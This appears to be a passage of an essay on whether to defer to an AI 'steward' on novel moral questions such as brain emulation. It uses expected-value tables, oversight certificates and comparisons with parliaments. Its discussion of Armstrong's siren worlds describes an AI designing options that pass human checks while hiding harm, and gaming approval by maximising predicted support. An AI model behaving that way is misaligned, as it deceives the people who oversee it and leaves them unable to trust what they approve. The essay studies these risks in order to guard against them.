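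Redwood Research also hopes that the first AIs people defer to won't need to be perfect, because AIs that are good enough would make their successors wiser and better aligned. It is fairly confident that something like this is possible, but unsure how it would work or how hard it would be to achieve. In decisions about copied minds, the first AI would need some way to recognise that its successor's concept of a person was better than its own. If it judged by its own concept, it could pass on a mistake in that concept while improving everything else about its successor.

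### How sure a judge would have to be

Suppose the steward favours a policy that people can't reverse, and let $p$ be the chance that its concept matches ours in this case. If the concepts match, the policy is worth 10 more than doing nothing. If they don't, it is worth 100 less. A reversible trial would gain 2 or lose 5. These numbers are invented. On average, the two options are worth

$$\text{policy} = 10p - 100(1-p) = 110p - 100$$

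$$\text{trial} = 2p - 5(1-p) = 7p - 5$$

| Chance of a match | Policy | Trial | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | −34 | −0.8 | Do nothing |
| 0.80 | −12 | 0.6 | Trial |
| 0.915 | 0.65 | 1.4 | Trial |
| 0.95 | 4.5 | 1.65 | Policy |

The policy beats doing nothing when $p$ is above 100/110, or about 0.91, and it beats the trial when $p$ is above 95/103, or about 0.92. A judge who gave the steward a 0.8 chance of being right should still refuse the policy. A larger possible loss raises the threshold. If the loss from a mismatch were 1,000 instead of 100, the policy would beat doing nothing only when $p$ was above 0.99.

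Doing nothing may also do harm, because people who might have been saved could die. If waiting loses 4 whenever the concepts match, the policy is better than waiting when the probability of a match is above 0.88, but that probability must be above 0.92 for the policy to be better than the trial.

A trial is worth more if it shows whether the concepts match. If it did, and people could then adopt the policy for a total gain of 9, the trial would be worth $14p - 5$ on average, and adopting the policy immediately would be better only if $p$ were above 0.99. But a trial of brain scans might not settle the question. It could show whether the emulations had the right memories and recognised their families, but not whether the customers had survived, since a faithful emulation would say it had survived either way.

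Tests on familiar cases can't determine $p$ either. Suppose that before any testing, a judge gives a 30% chance that the AI's concept matches ours everywhere, a 20% chance that it matches on familiar cases but not on copied minds, and a 50% chance that it is wrong about some familiar cases. A long test with a perfect score practically rules out the last possibility. The chance of a match on copied minds then rises from 0.3 to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.2), or 0.6, which is still too low even for the trial. Another million familiar cases wouldn't change that, because the two remaining concepts give the same answers on all of them.

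To raise $p$ further, the judge would need evidence that distinguishes those two concepts. It might come from cases that separate body from memory, from steering experiments that show which of the two the AI's decisions depend on, or from a training method that has extended other hidden concepts correctly. No method yet turns such evidence into a reliable estimate of $p$. A judge who distrusts any estimate could compare each option's worst case instead, but the result depends on which possibilities the judge considers.

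The calculation also assumes that people's concept of human interests gives an answer. If it doesn't, $p$ has no meaning, and the question becomes who has the right to decide.

### Compared with whom?

Requiring an AI steward to certify its values may seem unfair, because nobody requires this of a parliament. No parliament has decided what happens to copied minds either, and its record on familiar cases leaves the same uncertainty about how it would decide. The fair comparison is between the steward and the institutions that would otherwise decide. If the steward had an 80% chance of being right and a parliament had 65%, neither should adopt the irreversible policy. But a trial of the steward's plan would be worth 0.6 on average, and a trial of the parliament's plan would be worth −0.45.

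In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that people should eventually hand most important decisions to AIs. In the blogger's view, AIs could become much more compassionate and honest than people, because developers can train them to be virtuous, while evolution did not select people for virtue. AIs could also reason better and decide as fast as a rapidly changing world may require.

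Moral mistakes could be extremely serious in such a world. One theory in population ethics holds that a population is better the more total well-being it contains. Another holds that an extra life improves the world only if its well-being is above a certain level. Bentham's Bulldog estimates that the best world under the second theory might have about 1% of the value possible under the first. The best world under the first might be actively bad under the second, if it contained vast numbers of lives below that level. A steward that could fill computers with software minds would face this choice. Bentham's Bulldog thinks people are unlikely to get such questions right, and would often ignore the answer even if they knew it.

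Carlsmith notes that the usual arguments for value fragility apply to people as well as AIs, since they imply that small differences between people's values would be ruinous under extreme optimisation. Either those arguments overstate the danger, or we should also worry about giving any person or group the power to optimise that strongly.

Bentham's Bulldog wants AIs to meet several conditions before they are trusted with large decisions. They should show strong evidence that they aren't scheming, be good at philosophy, have stable preferences and remain willing to revise their values. They should also have a good record on smaller decisions, such as running a company, and then spend a period advising people on large ones. These conditions are sensible, but running a company tests an AI on familiar cases, and an AI could do it well for years without having to decide whether deleting a copy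 of a mind counts as a death.

One route the essay suggests is to give digital minds political rights, after which their growing numbers would let them make nearly all decisions. For the scan proposal, this assumes we already know how many voters a thousand copies count as, which is one of the hardest questions.

The weight the comparison deserves depends on which of the three accounts of a right answer is true. A wise AI could well do better than a parliament at finding moral facts, or at predicting what people would accept on reflection. But if people create the answer by deciding, even a much wiser AI can't make the decision for them.

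Another advantage of human institutions is that there are many of them. Suppose ten countries decide independently, each with a 60% chance of being right. On average four get it wrong, but the chance that all ten do is about 1 in 10,000. A single AI deciding for all ten with an 80% chance of being right does better on average, but has a 20% chance of making the same mistake everywhere. The countries could also learn from one another's mistakes. In practice, societies copy each other and share prejudices, as the history of slavery shows, so their decisions are far from independent. But the calculation still gives a reason not to put one AI in charge of every country, even if it is wiser than any of their governments.

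### A mind that has studied the edge cases

*AGI and Lock-in* (2023), published by Forethought, makes the stronger claim that people could preserve artificial general intelligence (AGI) minds that would give "(mostly) unambiguous judgments of novel situations". It defines AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person.

A mind can store much more than a text can. We can't tell what the people who wrote the Bible would have thought about many new technologies, because they didn't write down enough of their views. An AGI could spend a long time discussing edge cases with the people whose values it was meant to preserve. It could also keep a lot of data about them and use it to predict what they would have said. The report also mentions preserving whole human minds as emulations and asking them. For the scan proposal, that would mean asking emulations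 whether emulations are people.

A preserved mind could make a steward much more predictable. People could ask it about a thousand copies of Maria before anyone made the first, and object if they disliked the answer. But an unambiguous judgment can be wrong, or more definite than the concept it came from. If the islanders had taught an AGI their word "ave" before they saw an aeroplane, it might have told them firmly that aeroplanes were aves, although nothing in their usage settled the question. The discussions would also cover only the edge cases that someone had thought to bring up.

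*AGI and Lock-in* describes checks that would help. An institution could start fresh copies of the original AI, present the facts differently to each, and compare their conclusions. A version of this could detect the problem Edwin had on the island. One copy would first hear about the grandmother who woke up as an emulation, and another would first hear about the ten thousand clerks. If they reached different conclusions about what an emulation is, the order of the stories had determined their answers, and the question should go back to people.

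Agreement between the copies would be weaker evidence. If eleven copies each had an independent 10% chance of a mistake, their majority would be wrong only about 0.03% of the time. But if the original AI has the wrong concept of a person, all eleven copies have it too, and a vote among them won't reveal it.

### When people like the wrong option

Returning a question to people doesn't guarantee a good answer, because an AI can influence what they see. In *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*, Armstrong imagines an evil superintelligence that can only design future worlds for people to inspect. If they approve a world, the AI must create it exactly as designed. People can make only a limited number of checks, and a world is far more complicated than those checks, so the AI can design one that passes them all but contains terrible suffering where nobody looks. Armstrong calls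 this a siren world. He imagines visitors who find one strange at first, then feel they are learning what they have always valued, with each doubt leading to a new insight.

If some possible worlds look appealing but hide deliberate evil, anyone who searches all possible worlds for the most appealing one might find them, even if no evil AI is involved. They would also find what Armstrong calls marketing worlds, which hide no deliberate evil but were selected for seeming good instead of being good. He compares truly happy people with puppets that someone can make do anything. The puppets would do better on any test of how happy people appear, because happy people don't spend all their time showing that they are happy.

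Suppose 10,000 of the million possible versions of the scanning licence are good and would win a public vote. One other version is terrible but would win by the largest margin. A steward that proposed the version with the most predicted support would choose the terrible one. If it chose at random among the versions that would win, the chance of getting the terrible one would be about 1 in 10,000. Armstrong recommends this kind of random choice, and also likes a commenter's suggestion to take the first acceptable option.

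He also suggests limiting the options to those that follow from a few real decisions. Twenty-five yes-or-no choices lead to about 33 million possible worlds, which he thinks is few enough to be fairly safe. But this holds only if none of the choices puts in charge an AI that is trying to win the inspectors' approval. A steward that tried to maximise support in a consultation would break this condition, so even a million versions of a licence could be too many.

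Officials could reduce the danger by deciding for themselves which versions to put to the public and in what order. They could also give people several descriptions of the plan, including one written by its opponents. If most people approve of the scans under one description and object under another, they don't yet have a settled view, so they haven't approved the plan. More discussion would be better than choosing the more popular description.

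### A limited certificate

A value certificate could be useful without promising that the AI's concept is right everywhere. A draft for the health steward might look like this:

| Part | Draft terms |
|---|---|
| Cases tested | Treatment, prevention and funding decisions about living people |
| Features that never varied | Every person had one body, one stream of memories and no backup, and nobody could copy, pause or edit a person |
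| When a decision returns to people | It changes one of those features; fresh copies of the steward disagree; public support depends on the wording; or later generations couldn't undo it |
| Expiry | After two years, after any further training, or when a new kind of being first appears in the steward's records |

The terms should list the kinds of decisions the steward may make and require it to send all others back to people. A list of forbidden decisions would be weaker because of the nearest unblocked neighbour problem, in which an AI barred from one option chooses the most similar option still allowed. If the certificate prohibited only copying people, for example, the steward might approve a service that moved half of someone's memories into each of two programs.

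Officials could judge whether a decision is irreversible by using the definition of lock-in from *AGI and Lock-in*. A feature of the future becomes locked in when it was really uncertain before some event and far fewer possibilities remain afterwards. Granting votes to copies could meet this definition without destroying anything, because the new voters could block any attempt to change the rule.

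Officials should check for these conditions themselves, since a steward with the wrong concept of a person might not notice that a case involved a new kind of person. If 1% of a million yearly decisions came back to them and each took five hours, about thirty full-time officials could handle them. If half came back, the work would take nearly 1,500 officials, and a smaller team would probably start approving decisions without reading them. Officials should also look at the combined effect of many small steps. A steward might approve memory backups for stroke patients, then programs that fill in for damaged brain tissue, then programs that replace more of it, without any one step seeming unprecedented.

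The list of features would still be incomplete. Two cases might both seem to concern "living people" but differ in some way that no tester considered. The rule against irreversible decisions gives some protection, because it applies even when nobody has noticed what is new about a case.

### The certificate and the scan proposal

Under these terms, the steward couldn't grant the consortium's request, but it could make some of the decisions the request involves if officials added them to its permissions.

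| Part of the proposal | Who decides | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Registering diary models as living customers | The steward may refuse | People already agree on the answer, so testers can check the steward's |
| Torturing an emulation, or deleting every copy and backup | The steward may forbid it | If emulations can feel, this is wrong however people count the copies |
| Research on scans that leave the brain intact | The steward may approve it until someone wants to run the result | It resembles other medical research |
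| Destructive scans | People in each society | They disagree about whether the customer survives |
| Votes for copies | Legislatures, before anyone runs a copy | The copies could otherwise vote on their own status |

Societies that wanted to allow destructive scans might begin with a trial, but it would be hard to reverse because nobody can undo a scan. Volunteers with only a few weeks to live would have the least to lose, but ending the trial by deleting their emulations might kill them. A careful trial would need the money and legal guarantees to keep every emulation running for as long as it wished, even if the society later banned new scans. Those commitments would make the loss from a mistake larger than the 5 in the earlier example, so the steward's plan would have to be more certain to justify even a trial.

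The steward could reduce the harm of waiting by letting people have their brains chemically preserved after they die, while not yet allowing anyone to run emulations made from them. This would take nothing from the living, and a later decision to allow emulation might still help some of the dead. But it would help only if preservation kept whatever makes someone the same person, which nobody can yet confirm.
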